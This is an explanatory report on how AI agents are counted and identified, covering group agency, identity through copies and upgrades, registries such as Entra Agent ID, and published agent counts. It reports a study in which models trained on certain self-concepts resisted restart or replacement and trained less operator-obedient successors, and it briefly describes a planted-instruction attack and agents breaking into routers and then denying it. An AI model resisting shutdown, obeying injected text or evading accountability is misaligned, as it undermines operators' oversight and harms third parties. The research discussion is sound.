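Measures of this kind can also give different results at different times. *Community First Theory* applied related measures to dividing cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Early on, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the time there were eight cells, the futures of 27% depended almost entirely on their own states. Some of the coupling returned before the next division. The number of cells would be a poor guide to the number of informational individuals at any of these stages.

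### A group over and above its members

Self-maintenance and prediction do not settle whether a committee or company is an agent in addition to its members. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that it can be, because a group that tries to be rational cannot always adopt the majority view on each question.

Suppose three trustees of a charity are deciding whether to pay for a village well. They agree to fund it if and only if the village needs a well and the charity can afford one.

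| Trustee | Does the village need it? | Can the charity afford it? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clara | Yes | No | No |
| Dev | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions for funding the well but refuses to fund it, even though each trustee is consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes it as a general form of a paradox that legal scholars had found in courts, where judges can reach one verdict by voting on the issues and another by voting on the outcome.

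The trustees could vote on the two conditions and accept whatever follows. The charity would then fund the well, although two of its three trustees think it shouldn't. Or they could vote only on the funding, and the charity would refuse without having a consistent set of reasons. Pettit argues that any group with declared purposes will face such conflicts and must resolve them by making its judgments consistent as a group. In Pettit's view, groups that do this are subjects with intentions of their own.

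The group's judgments still depend entirely on its members, but to predict whether the charity will fund the well, we need to know the trustees' views on the two conditions as well as on funding. Suppose Dev changes his mind on both conditions, so that he thinks the village needs the well but the charity cannot afford it. The trustees' views on funding stay the same, with Amir for it and Clara and Dev against. But a majority now believes that the charity can't afford the well, so voting on the conditions leads the charity to refuse. List and Pettit say that the group's judgment depends on the members' sets of judgments, not on their judgments one proposition at a time. They regard the charity as an agent in its own right without supposing that anything mysterious has been added to the trustees.

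On this view, a charity that reasons in this way is a fourth agent. Defenders of the view usually apply Dennett's test to groups, arguing that we can better explain and predict the charity's actions if we treat it as an agent.

Opponents reply that the members can vote strategically. In the original case, Clara believes that the village needs the well but opposes funding it. If she expects the vote on the conditions to go against her, she can vote that the village doesn't need it. Dev, who believes this, votes the same way, and the charity refuses. Its official position is that the village doesn't need a well, although two of the three trustees believe that it does. Someone who took that position as the charity's belief would expect it to reject a cheaper well next year too, while someone who understood Clara's reasons would expect her to vote for it. Treating the charity as three people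 gives the better prediction here, so Dennett's test counts against treating it as a fourth agent.

The reply shows that voting on the conditions doesn't always produce a group agent. It doesn't rule out group agents, because trustees who vote sincerely, or who don't know how the others will vote, may give the charity a stable set of judgments that predicts its decisions well.

### Counting Ruth and Ben

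These theories conflict in the case of the umbrella shops, because Ruth and Ben share a goal but know different things and have no procedure for reaching joint judgments.

| Criterion | Before they have a phone | With Ruth's daily call |
|---|---|---|
| One set of beliefs and desires | 2 | 1, for predicting where the van goes |
| Team theory | 2 members, by assumption | 2 members, who do as well as 1 |
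| Decisions that respond to one utility | 1 | 1 |
| A self-maintaining network | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| Information carried forward | No fixed number | No fixed number |
| Consistent group judgments | 2 | 2 |

Suppose that before they have a phone, Ruth and Ben each send for the van whenever it rains in their own town. When it rains in both towns, an observer who treats them as a single mind that knows the weather in both will expect one request, but the depot will receive two. Once they have the daily call, the same observer will predict every request correctly. The causal procedure gives one agent with or without the phone, because it groups decisions by their goal, and their goal never changes. The biological criterion gives at least two, because Ruth and Ben have separate bodies and a phone line does not join their metabolisms. List and Pettit would not recognise a group agent, because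 their account requires more than people acting together on their expectations of one another.

### Is the count arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues argue that no fact about a system settles such disagreements by itself. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' account, divide it into four properties, and claim that each depends on a prior choice. They call this set of choices a reference frame.

The first choice is where to draw the system's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that we can treat a stick in someone's hand as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Similarly, we can draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers of the network. The second is the set of causal variables, which determines whether a system appears to be the source of its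 actions. The third is a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, since any system can have a trivial goal.

The last choice is what counts as adapting. If a fixed rule gives a different response to each input, we could call it adaptive because its output changes with its input, or not adaptive because it always gives the same response to the same input.

Kenton and colleagues agree that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller left the cheese out of the mouse's graph, then according to the procedure, the mouse's goal would be to be in a particular square.

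Abel and colleagues repeatedly describe these choices of reference frame as arbitrary, but their examples show only that the answer depends on the choice. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Neither frame is the true one, but someone about to step onto the track has a good reason to prefer the second, and people can get the speed wrong in either frame. Abel and colleagues allow for such reasons when they ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one.

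The number of agents in a system can depend on which variables a graph of it includes, and a count can still be right or wrong for a given graph. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of actor-critic learning, in which one component, the actor, chooses an action and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to choose the action with the highest estimate, while the critic tries to make its estimates match the actual reward. Because these goals differ, a graph that includes all the variables contains two agents. A coarser graph with only some of the variables contains one agent, which tries to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate.

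They reject a third graph, which treats the critic as an agent but not the actor, because it would imply that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, when it plainly is. Like the coarse graph, it has one agent, but it is a mistake rather than another legitimate way to frame the system.

Barandiaran and colleagues could still object that someone has to choose the frame, and that this person is also an agent. The objection has force against a theory that tries to explain agents entirely by observers' choices, but less against a method of counting. A biologist, for example, can count the bacteria on a slide without a theory of what makes the biologist one agent.

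The purpose of a count can severely restrict the choice of frame. A doctor treating Ruth and Ben has two patients, whatever they do with their profits. An accountant working out those profits can treat the shops as one business. The van depot needs to predict how many requests it will get on a wet morning. Before Ruth and Ben have a phone, a depot that counts them as one will predict the wrong number whenever it rains in both towns.

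## Is a copy, a restarted run or an upgraded system the same agent?

Developers restart agents, copy them, shorten their histories, rewrite their prompts and move them to newer models. Whether the result is still the same agent depends on which part of the system has to be preserved.

### Five candidates and five changes

Suppose the company uses build A, the single loop with three tools, every month and lets it keep a file of notes between runs. One note is a reminder that the northern office sends its figures a day late. "The sales agent" could then refer to any of these:

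- the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its output
- the serving process, the program that runs those weights on particular machines
- one conversation, such as the run that produces the March report
- a persona, the stable character that the model's replies express
- the configuration together with its file of notes

Suppose five things happen during the March run. The server fails after the query, and the harness resumes the run on another machine from its saved history. A developer copies that history so that one run can write for the regional managers and another for the board. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. The developer rewrites the system prompt to make the reports more upbeat, then moves the system to a newer model.

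| Candidate | Restart | Copy | Summarised history | Changed prompt | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Survive | Survive and serve both runs | Survive | Survive | Replaced |
| Serving process | Ends | Survives and may serve both runs | Survives | Survives | Another takes over |
| Conversation | Survives as saved text | Splits in two | Survives in part | Survives with new instructions | Only the text survives |
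| Persona | Very likely returns | Appears in both runs | Probably survives | May change | May change |
| Configuration and notes | Survive | Survive, perhaps with shared notes | Survive | Notes survive, prompt changes | Notes survive, model changes |

Strictly speaking, a new prompt or model makes a different configuration. But the note about the northern office carries over, and the company will probably keep calling the agent "the sales agent", much as it would keep a department's name after replacing the manager and the procedures.

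A restart is harmless only if the harness has saved what the resumed run needs. If the server had failed after the email went out but before the harness recorded the confirmation, the resumed run would have had no record of the email and might have sent it again.

### Memory, continuity and branching

In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that memory makes someone the same person over time. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) contrasts this with Derek Parfit's more permissive account. For Parfit, two stages of a life are "connected" if a direct causal link joins them, such as a memory, a lasting belief or an earlier intention that is later carried out. They are "continuous" if overlapping chains of such links join them, even when no direct memory remains.

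The difference matters when a harness summarises an agent's history. Suppose the sales agent works on an annual report for so long that the harness summarises its history twice, and by the end nothing in the context mentions the first query. Under a strict memory test, the last stage would be a different agent from the first. On Parfit's account the two are continuous, because the query shaped the first summary, which shaped the second, which shapes the report.

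Other philosophers hold that a person stays the same person by keeping the same body or brain. If the sales agent's identity depended on a particular machine in the same way, the agent would have ended when the server failed. *Against Coercion* (2026) instead applies the psychological view to digital agents. It requires stable clusters of core characteristics that change slowly, if at all, but allows superficial ones to vary.

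Copying is a problem for any view of this kind. Let O be the March run before the developer copies it, M the run that then writes for the managers, and B the run that writes for the board. M and B both have O's whole history, so both are continuous with O to the same degree. If continuity were enough for identity, then:

M = O and B = O, so M = B

But M and B are not the same agent. They write different reports, and neither can read what the other is doing, so continuity alone cannot make two systems the same agent.

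One solution is to say that an agent survives only if it continues without branching. O would then end as soon as someone copied it, even if the original run carried on undisturbed, but it would have survived if the copying had failed. Another solution is to say that two agents existed from the start and shared a history until the copy. The number of agents running at noon would then depend on whether a developer made a copy at one o'clock.

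Parfit's own answer was that identity is not what matters. *Never forget where you came from*, by Moore and Gottlieb, summarises one of his cases, in which a copy of me is not me, but I have just as much reason to care about its future as about my own. Parfit's answer seems the most useful one for the sales agent. If the original query was faulty, both reports inherit the fault, whichever run we call the original. An investigator needs to know which turns M and B share and when they diverged, and the harness can record both facts.

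### Chalmers and the thread of a conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to conversation-based threads of memory. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise the argument in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a model considered as an abstract function does not change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. Companies may also run many conversations at once on one machine, and may send successive turns of one conversation to different data centres.

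A better candidate is a "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of the hardware. But some products switch models partway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each succeeds the one before. In the definition quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), one instance succeeds another if it receives the earlier instance's conversation history, including the latest input and output, as its context.

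By this definition, the March run is still the same agent after the restart and the change of model. Copying O produces two successors, and so two threads with the same beginning. The summary case is less clear, because the next instance receives a summary in place of the history. If models from three vendors took turns on one complete history, they would also form a single thread, so a version of build E that worked this way would be one agent.

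Congdon is right that a program could switch models at every token and probably still produce coherent text, so a thread has no definite model behind it, but Chalmers' definition doesn't require one. A bigger worry is that a thread can continue when everything except the text changes. Congdon asks whether the interlocutor is still the same after a user tells the model to act as a villain or a code interpreter.

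The philosopher Jonathan Birch considers the persisting interlocutor an illusion. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes his analogy with a patient who sees a different doctor at each appointment. Detailed notes help the next doctor, but they do not make the two doctors the same person. Keeling and Street reply that the doctors also differ in their memories and dispositions. They argue that the two would be psychologically continuous if the second were a functional duplicate of the first, as two running instances of one model are.

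That reply does not cover a change of model. Keeling and Street therefore locate the character in the exchange between the user and whichever models take part. They argue that if attributing beliefs and intentions to the character is the most efficient way to predict the conversation, then the character is real and can persist across several models. This argument relies on Dennett's approach to minds, which they find plausible but do not try to prove.

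### What the transcript leaves out

Chalmers and Birch both treat the transcript as the main link between one step and the next. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the numbers a model computes as it processes each token provide a much richer link. The server stores these numbers in a cache, where later steps can look them up. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 such links, each carrying 128 numbers.

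Some of this stored information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found activity representing "rabbit" before the model wrote the first word of its line. The plan then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

If the conversation moves to another server in the middle of the line, the provider normally rebuilds the cache by running the same model over the transcript. This recreates almost the same internal state, including the plan. A different model cannot use the old cache and has to build its own from the text, so the line may end with another rhyme, such as "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model probably replaces one mind with another, which favours identifying the mind with the virtual instance rather than the thread.

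For the sales agent, this makes a restart much less disruptive than an upgrade. But the argument is strongest when the model changes mid-sentence. Between turns, the query, the rows and the draft are all in the history, so a new model would probably lose less. The conclusion also assumes that mental states depend on internal representations. Someone who judges by behaviour, as Keeling and Street do, could accept all the engineering claims and still count one character.

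The paper's second line of evidence is about personas. Researchers have found "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Increasing activity along one of these directions changes the model's behaviour across many unrelated topics. In a study of three open-weight models playing 275 roles, the roles differed mainly in how far they were from the default helpful assistant. Teachers and librarians were close to it, and ghosts and demons were far away.

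Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on how a persona lasts through a conversation. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious and, without changing the transcript, moved the cache for the model's past replies by about 15% along the assistant direction. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one always called itself a "language model". So the transcript alone did not determine which persona answered.

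They end with three candidates for what a mind is and do not choose between them. A mind could be a virtual instance, the part of an instance in which one persona is active, or the machinery in a model that produces a given persona wherever it appears. Build D's three identical loops would contain three minds on either of the first two views, but only one on the third.

Each view has a drawback. If a new persona is a new mind, that mind begins with access to someone else's memories. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People still regard him as one man. If all appearances of a persona are one mind, that mind can believe contradictory things in two conversations that share no memories.

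Even on the persona views, rewriting a prompt would not necessarily create a new mind. The paper cites evidence that playing a role usually leaves the underlying assistant persona in place, so a request for upbeat reports would probably change only the role. The last view also requires personas to have definite boundaries, and so far the evidence only partly supports this.

### The sceptical case

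Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that there is a stable agent to track through copying, restarts and upgrades. They argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, continuous within a session, persistent across sessions, and consistent. All four conditions are difficult for language models to meet because the models keep no state between calls, their output is partly random and very sensitive to small changes in wording, and all their input is text.

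The simplest case is a single prompt and a single answer. If the prompt is "You are a careful sales analyst", the text is the only record of the analyst, and it doesn't separate the analyst from the model, the user's instructions or the business it describes. If someone sends a second prompt meant for the same analyst, a reader can't tell from the two answers whether they came from one agent or two.

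Adding the history makes the answers more coherent, but the agent's persistence then depends on whoever selects and shortens that history. Perrier and Bennett regard a memory file as just more context. Neither memory files nor tools determine where one agent ends and another begins, because two agents can share part of a memory file, one agent can switch between files, and several agents can use the same tools.

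Someone who locates the agent in the model, harness and memory together can accept nearly all of this. The model is stateless, but the whole system isn't, because the harness keeps the history. The harness's records also mark the boundary, since they show which calls belong to which run and which tools each run may use, so the text doesn't have to show it. Perrier and Bennett allow that a traditional software agent persists through its code, and a harness is also code.

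They answer that the model can still contradict its own notes, however good the memory system is. This is a serious objection to relying on the sales agent, but an employee who forgets last month's report and contradicts it is still the same employee. Randomness is a weak objection for a similar reason. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes someone who lists possible activities, gives each a probability, and commits to whichever one a random draw selects. They are still the same person after the draw.

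The sceptics have a better case when the harness's own records overlap. If two runs of the sales agent wrote to the same history as well as the same notes, each would continue the other's work, and there would be no obvious place to divide the combined system.

### Measuring an agent's identity

Perrier and Bennett also propose measuring stability. Their *Agent Identity Evals* defines five scores, each from 0 to 1. They tested the scores on simulated agents running on GPT-4o mini, in five experiments that each focused on one score.

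| Score | What the tester checks | Result in its own experiment | Experiments with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Do repeated starts from one prompt give the expected name and role? | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Continuity | Can the agent recall facts from earlier in the session? | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Consistency | Do reworded questions get equivalent answers? | 0 | 4 of 5 |
| Persistence | Do its identity and goals stay similar across sessions? | 1 | 3 of 5 |
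| Recovery | Does it return to its original state after a misleading prompt and corrections? | 0 | 1 of 5 |

For identifiability, the tester starts the agent N times and asks it to describe itself. If Iⱼ is the description from start j and r is an expected description, the score is:

max over r of (1/N) × the number of starts for which d(Iⱼ, r) ≤ δ

Here d measures how different two descriptions are, and δ is the largest difference that still counts as a match. Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that a score of zero doesn't mean the agent had no identity, and that a looser matching rule might give a higher score.

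The persistence score has a more serious flaw. It compares the difference between successive sessions with the largest difference between any two sessions. An agent that drifted steadily in one direction over 11 sessions would score 0.9, because each step is a tenth of the total drift. An agent that alternated between two slightly different wordings of the same goal would score close to 0.

The researchers also gave the agents planning tasks and found no simple relationship between identity and performance. Agents with tools planned well even with an identifiability score of zero. In another experiment, agents had perfect persistence with or without a system for retrieving stored memories, but they chose and described their tools less well when they had the system.

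These scores measure how alike an agent's stages are, so they cannot settle the problem of copies. M and B could describe themselves identically and remember the same query perfectly, which would earn them the highest scores for identifiability even though they are two runs.

### Which self does a model adopt?

How a model answers questions about its copies depends on its training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the current running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version described what "I" refers to and when it ends, but contained no wishes or value judgements.

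The researchers then told the models about an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether it was the same self. They also proposed shutting down the current deployment and giving its work to the identical one.

| What the model identifies with | Says the identical deployment is itself | Approves the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% |
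| Running process | 0% | 11% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% |

Models trained to identify with their weights also rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than untrained models did. Those trained to identify with the running process rejected a restart 52 points more often. A sales agent could therefore object to an upgrade or to a restart, depending on which description of itself it was trained on, even if neither change affected the quality of its reports.

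Hao and Ho's results show that a developer can't find out whether a copy is the same agent by asking it. The study leaves open whether a deployed agent would resist a restart, because the questions were hypothetical and multiple-choice, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They also point out that OpenAI's published specification for its models does not define what "I" refers to, and that Anthropic's describes Claude as a character but does not settle how that character relates to the underlying network.

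The answer could also affect how a model trains its successor. In another scenario, the models chose how to train a more capable model that would replace them. Models without the added training chose a successor that follows its human operator in 96% of cases. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made that choice in only 41 to 46% of cases, and about as often chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves.

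## How do registries and identity systems count agents?

An organisation that gives agents identifiers needs a rule for when to issue a new one. An identifier is a unique string, like a serial number, that can refer to a product, a configuration, a run, a credential (the login or key that software presents to a service) or an owner.

Suppose the company has chosen build C, the main loop with three subagents. In March, 25 managers each request one report a day on 20 days, which makes 500 jobs. The developer has replaced the shared login with two, one for the querying subagent to access the database and one for the emailing subagent to access the mail server. An operations manager is responsible for the whole system.

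| What gets an identifier | Number in March |
|---|---|
| The product | 1 |
| Each configuration | 4 |
| Each job | 500 |
| Each run | 2,000 |
| Each credential | 2 |
| Each responsible owner | 1 |
| Each person who uses the system | 25 |

The number of runs also depends on the period counted. If all 25 managers ask for their reports at nine o'clock, at most 50 runs are open at once, two for each job. Over a year at the same rate, the same four configurations would produce 24,000 runs.

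### One identifier for each conversation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early and detailed proposal, suggests giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which it defines as a context window together with the user who started it. An instance is close to a run, and is usually one chat session.

The proposed ID for an AI instance is modelled on the aircraft tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history. The ID would contain an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier would have one part for the system and another for the instance, and the system part would change if the developer replaced the underlying model. The attributes could include the developer's published safety information, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or that it started.

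Chan and colleagues chose instances because two sessions with the same system can behave very differently. One user may have given harmful instructions, or an attacker may have taken over one session by hiding instructions in a web page. Existing identifiers are too coarse to separate such cases. A user account covers everything one person's agents do. An API token, the key a program presents to an online service, usually identifies only a user or a device. The same agent would also use different tokens for a hotel's booking site and an airline. An agent could state its name in every request, but an attacker could copy the name.

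Under this rule, each job in builds A and B has one ID, each job in build C has four, and build D has three. The proposal also covers the restarts and copies that cause trouble for theories of identity. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a saved conversation should keep its ID when a user reloads it, since its earlier incidents still help explain its behaviour. If a user continues a conversation in two directions, each branch gets a new ID linked to their common ancestor. The managers' run and the board's run would therefore have different IDs, both linked to the original.

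A system made of several instances would get its own ID in addition to its parts' IDs, because the parts can also go on working separately. Build E could then have four IDs, one for each vendor's loop and one for the whole chain. But only someone who could see all three loops could issue the ID for the chain.

The links between IDs matter most when an agent starts others. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts subagents that use several companies' models to make the calls. The telephone company records each subagent's ID with its call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace them through internet addresses too, so the IDs might only save time.

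The user could also avoid the links by running the models on their own computer, or by pasting an old conversation into a new session by hand. An ID is useful as evidence only if nobody can fake it. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, which encrypted connections address, or invent one and attribute it to a trusted company, which digital signatures address. An attacker might also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, and preventing this requires a way to bind each ID to the outputs of one instance. Even a sound system could reduce privacy, because businesses could use a long-lived agent's ID to follow its user from site to site, as they do with cookies.

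The paper recommends limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. The schemes companies have built since mostly attach identifiers to something larger than a conversation.

### A card for each service

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could find and use one another, and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. A company that offers an agent through the protocol publishes an "agent card", a file that other programs can read. The card lists the agent's name, web address, login methods and "skills". Here, "skills" are descriptions of the service on offer, not packages of instructions for a model to load.

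The card therefore identifies a service at an address. The protocol treats an agent's inner workings as private, so the company could publish build C with one card, and a program using it could not tell whether one loop or four had done the work. The company could also give each subagent its own address and publish four cards. Each task gets a separate identifier, so both sides can refer to a particular report, but the card would be the same for all 500 jobs.

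### One identity for each "logical agent"

Companies also need to control what agents can do inside their own networks. Many use Microsoft's Entra, which manages the accounts and permissions of staff and software. Microsoft now offers Entra's service for agents, Entra Agent ID, to all customers.

Each agent identity in Entra has a unique number, a display name and, usually, a "sponsor", the person or group accountable for it. An administrator creates the identity from a template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, the identity has no password or key of its own. The software uses the blueprint's credentials to obtain tokens, temporary passes that name the agent identity.

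Microsoft advises customers to create one identity for each "logical agent". It suggests using several when the customer needs to know which agent took an action, wants to create or remove the agents independently, or has given them distinct responsibilities. One identity is enough if the customer only needs to know that "the system" acted. The four configurations in build C could therefore have four identities or share one, depending on what the company wants to record in its logs.

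Copies of an agent don't need separate identities, even if each has its own memory. In Microsoft's example, a retailer has three agents that handle store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory. They share a codebase and a runtime environment but get three identities because each needs access to different data. If the retailer ran 50 copies of one of these agents to cope with a busy day, all 50 would use the same identity.

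Build D is harder to classify because its three loops have the same model, prompt and tools. The advice about copies suggests one identity. But Microsoft also describes a "Sales Assistant Agent" that an organisation deploys separately for North America, South America, large businesses, small and medium-sized businesses, and startups. Each of the five deployments gets its own identity from a single blueprint. This example is consistent with the advice if the sales teams need different permissions or separate control. If the northern region's loop may read only northern sales, build D has three identities, but if all three loops may read everything, it has one.

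In its list of best practices, Microsoft advises a unique identity for each "agent instance", so that a customer can disable or update one without affecting the others. By "instance" Microsoft appears to mean a deployment, such as the North American sales assistant, because elsewhere it calls one identity per meeting or document impractical and tells developers to distinguish sessions within their own software. A developer who used "instance" as Chan and colleagues do would instead create 2,000 identities in March.

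Entra's closest equivalent to an ID for each instance is a temporary identity. A main agent can create one for a particular interaction and delete it when the session ends, which limits the damage if someone misuses it. If the company used one for every run, it would create 2,000 in March, but its directory could contain none of them once those sessions ended. Entra's identities can obtain tokens only within the organisation that created them, whereas Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal was for IDs that would let unrelated services recognise the same agent.

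Counting accounts instead of identities can count one agent twice. An agent that needs its own mailbox gets a second account, like an employee's, with a different ID number. One of Microsoft's logs lists requests made through the agent's identity as coming from an application, and requests made through its second account as coming from a user. Microsoft tells administrators to combine this log with the sign-in records to identify which entries came from agents.

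### Why permissions often set the unit

When the sales database receives a query, it gets the query text and a token. It has no access to the model's context or the number of loops the harness is running, so it uses the token alone to determine whether to return the rows, and it can log only the identity named in the token. An administrator who controls access therefore treats that identity as the agent.

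This means a subtask can be a separate unit without having a separate loop. A distinct tool set gives the developer a natural place to divide permissions. In build B, where one loop changes its prompt and tools as it goes, the developer could register three identities: one allowed to read the sales tables, one to write to a drafts folder, and one to send mail to the regional managers. If the third starts sending strange messages, an administrator can disable it, and the loop will still be able to query and draft. The logs will also show which stage took each action.

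All four loops in build C could also share one identity, in which case the database would treat them as one agent. An administrator couldn't revoke the emailing subagent's access without revoking the others', and would need the harness's records to find out which loop had run a query.

Separate identities inside one loop give less protection than they may seem to. Build A could have the same three identities, because the harness can choose a different login for each tool. But its model can call any of the tools on any turn, so the loop has all three sets of permissions. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a customer record, and the model follows it by emailing the sales figures to one of the managers with a false warning. The log will correctly show that the emailing identity sent the message, but not that the instruction came from a customer record the querying identity had read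 three turns earlier.

All three identities get their tokens through a shared blueprint, so a thief who steals the blueprint's credentials could also act as any of them. Microsoft therefore recommends one blueprint for each "trust boundary", meaning a set of parts that a single break-in would probably compromise together. The three stages of build B run in the same program and would share a blueprint. Build E's loops belong to three vendors, so they would normally have three blueprints. Microsoft also explains that an administrator can shut down every agent made from a blueprint by disabling it.

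The identity that receives permissions is a steadier unit to count than the permissions themselves, which can change with the person using the agent. When an agent works for a signed-in employee, Entra can issue a token that identifies the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor, and the agent can then reach only that employee's data. The same querying agent might retrieve northern sales for one manager and southern sales for another, but its identity stays the same. Counting a new agent for each set of permissions would turn this one agent into as many as 25.

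### The question the US standards agency has left open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been consulting companies on agent identity since early 2026. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task. It also asks whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

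The count would depend on how long an identity lasts and what it is tied to. If each identity lasted for one task, the sales system would have 500 in March. If identities were tied to hardware, a run that moved to another machine would need a new one. An identity tied to the organisation might cover everything the company runs.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's description of a conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans to follow it with a project that demonstrates agent identification in practice. On the agency's website, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) discussed design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October. NIST provides a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis on the project's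 page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" in place of "AI". American companies therefore have no official rule yet for when one agent's identity ends and another's begins.

### From 30 agents to 50 million

Published counts of agents differ by a factor of more than a million, largely because they count different things. The 2025 AI Agent Index counts products and lists 30. Each must be sufficiently autonomous and prominent, and available to the public. The first edition, a year earlier, listed 67 under different criteria, so the drop doesn't mean that companies withdrew half of their agents.

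Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, counted each registered account as an agent. Within days it was advertising about 1.5 million agents, and the high number helped make it famous. The security company Wiz then found that the site's database was open to anyone and that the accounts belonged to about 17,000 people, who had an average of roughly 88 each. Nothing limited how many agents a person could register, so a short script could create thousands. The site also couldn't check whether an account's posts came from an AI or a person. The 1.5 million was an accurate count of registrations but a poor guide to how many language models were at work on the site.

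The largest company count comes from Microsoft's Agent 365, a product for managing a business's agents, including those built with other companies' technology. On an earnings call in July 2026, two months after the product's launch, Microsoft (2026) said that tens of thousands of companies had registered nearly 40 million agents, which is between 400 and 2,000 per company. In October, chief executive Satya Nadella said the registry held over 50 million, up more than 30% in a quarter, according to Duprey (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*. AlphaSense's summary of the same call, *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, gives the same figures.

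In the July call, Microsoft didn't define "agent" or say how many were active. If the registry follows the company's advice on identities, its entries are closer to configurations than to runs, and the number of runs would be far higher than the number of entries. But a registry also keeps agents that an employee tried once and forgot, and agents made on Microsoft's platforms can get an ID automatically. Nadella's other October figure, 7.6 billion agent activities audited to date, comes to about 150 for each registered agent. That average would be the same whether the activity was spread evenly across all the agents or came from only a tenth of them.

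Microsoft has a commercial interest in the number of agents counted. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that thousands of organisations have bought E7, a Microsoft bundle that includes Agent 365. E7 is priced by the seat, so registering another agent doesn't in itself raise the bill. But more agents make a tool for managing them easier to sell, and Microsoft increasingly charges for what agents use as well. Nadella told investors that this expands the company's market.

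A single company's count can be easier to interpret. On the July call, Nadella said the clothing company Levi Strauss was bringing more than 1,000 "domain-specific agents" onto one platform. The phrase suggests that each agent has a different job, and so probably its own configuration, but we would need a list of their prompts and tools to confirm this.

The forecasts are much larger. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicted in April that the average global Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, an increase of at least 10,000-fold in three years. Gartner's announcement doesn't define an agent or explain its method. The jump may come from a change in what counts as an agent, from a few official projects in 2025 to anything an employee sets up in 2028. EY has rolled out E7 to 400,000 employees, and a firm of that size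 would reach 150,000 agents if three in eight employees made one each.

Gartner also gains from concern about large numbers of agents. The announcement promotes its paid research on governing agents, and in October it published a ranking of platforms for managing them. Quickenden (2026), in *Microsoft Leads Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Agent Management*, repeats the 150,000 forecast to explain why companies need such platforms. Microsoft, a seller, is more closely linked to another widely quoted figure, 1.3 billion agents worldwide by 2028. Identra's *What is Microsoft Entra Agent ID?* traces that figure to a Microsoft-sponsored publication from May 2025 by the research firm IDC.

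A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has an interest in high numbers, but nobody will be able to check it without a definition of "agent". A firm with 75 systems like the sales report system would have 300 agents in 2028 if Gartner counted configurations, and 150,000 a month if it counted runs.

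## Which AI agent does the law hold to account?

Arbel and colleagues argue that when an agent causes harm, a court cannot decide who pays for it until it knows which AI caused it.

Their household example shows how hard that can be. It involves the Claude agent's seventeen copies, the service built on another company's model and the small open-source agents. It also involves Alexa, which runs the home's devices, and MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network-mapping service. Together, the AIs find routers with a known weakness and enter the default passwords. After the FBI's visit, the householder asks Claude to investigate. Claude, Alexa and the outside service all report that they stayed within the householder's instructions. MeshBoost says its AIs only relay what users give them. The small agents no longer exist. A log shows that "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes,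 but nobody admits to running it.

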